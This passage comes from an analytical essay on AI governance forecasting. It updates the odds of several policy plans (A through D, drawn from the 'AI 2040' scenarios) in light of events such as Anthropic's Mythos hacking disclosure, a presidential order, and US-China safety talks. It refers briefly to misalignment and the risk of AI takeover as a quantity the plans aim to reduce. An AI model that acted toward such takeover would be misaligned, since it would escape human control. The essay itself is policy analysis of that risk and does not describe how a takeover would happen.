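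Others expect a crisis to create political will without much campaigning, in which case the time would be better spent preparing technology to verify an agreement. Segerie replies that officials interpret a crisis through what they already believe. After Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Mythos, the officials he met became more interested in cyberattacks but not in other AI risks. President Trump's June order fits that account, since its threshold is based only on hacking ability. A crisis may therefore increase political will without directing it at misalignment.

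### What has happened since the estimates

The AI Futures Project published its scenario on July 9, shortly before the Hugging Face breach. It was still updating the supplements on September 23, so its odds may already reflect the summer's break-ins and Amodei's call to pace the frontier. The odds should also reflect Anthropic's February decision to drop its pledge, which came after Greenblatt's first estimates and made Plan C less likely.

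Later events should change the odds only if they were more likely to precede one plan than another. Much political news should not change them, because all the plans in *AI 2040* share the same history until 2029, including a transparency law and an election dominated by AI. A modest federal law or a successful campaign against data centers would therefore do little to raise the odds of Plan A.

Some events since late September are more informative:

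- Plan C should become somewhat more likely, because Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks without an incident to force it.
- C+ should rise a little, because Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding limits and Democrats have won Congress, though Trump can veto any law until January 2029.
- Plan B has no clear direction. The November rule on overseas data centers may lengthen the American lead, but the administration has shown no intention of using a longer lead for safety.
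- Plan A should rise slightly because Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI safety, but only slightly, because they have not publicly discussed inspections.

Faster AI progress makes Plan A harder to achieve, because the monitoring technology is not ready and earlier arrival of powerful AI leaves less time to reach a verified agreement. In August the AI Futures Project slightly shortened its timelines and estimated that AI progress was moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted.

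Any probability that the higher tiers gain would most likely come from Plan D. *Plan A by AI 2040* warns that opinions are shifting so quickly that current ones "don't tell us much about next year", which is a good reason to keep the changes small. Even a shift of ten percentage points from D to C, which would be large for a few months of news, would lower the risk of takeover by only 1.5 points on Lifland's figures.
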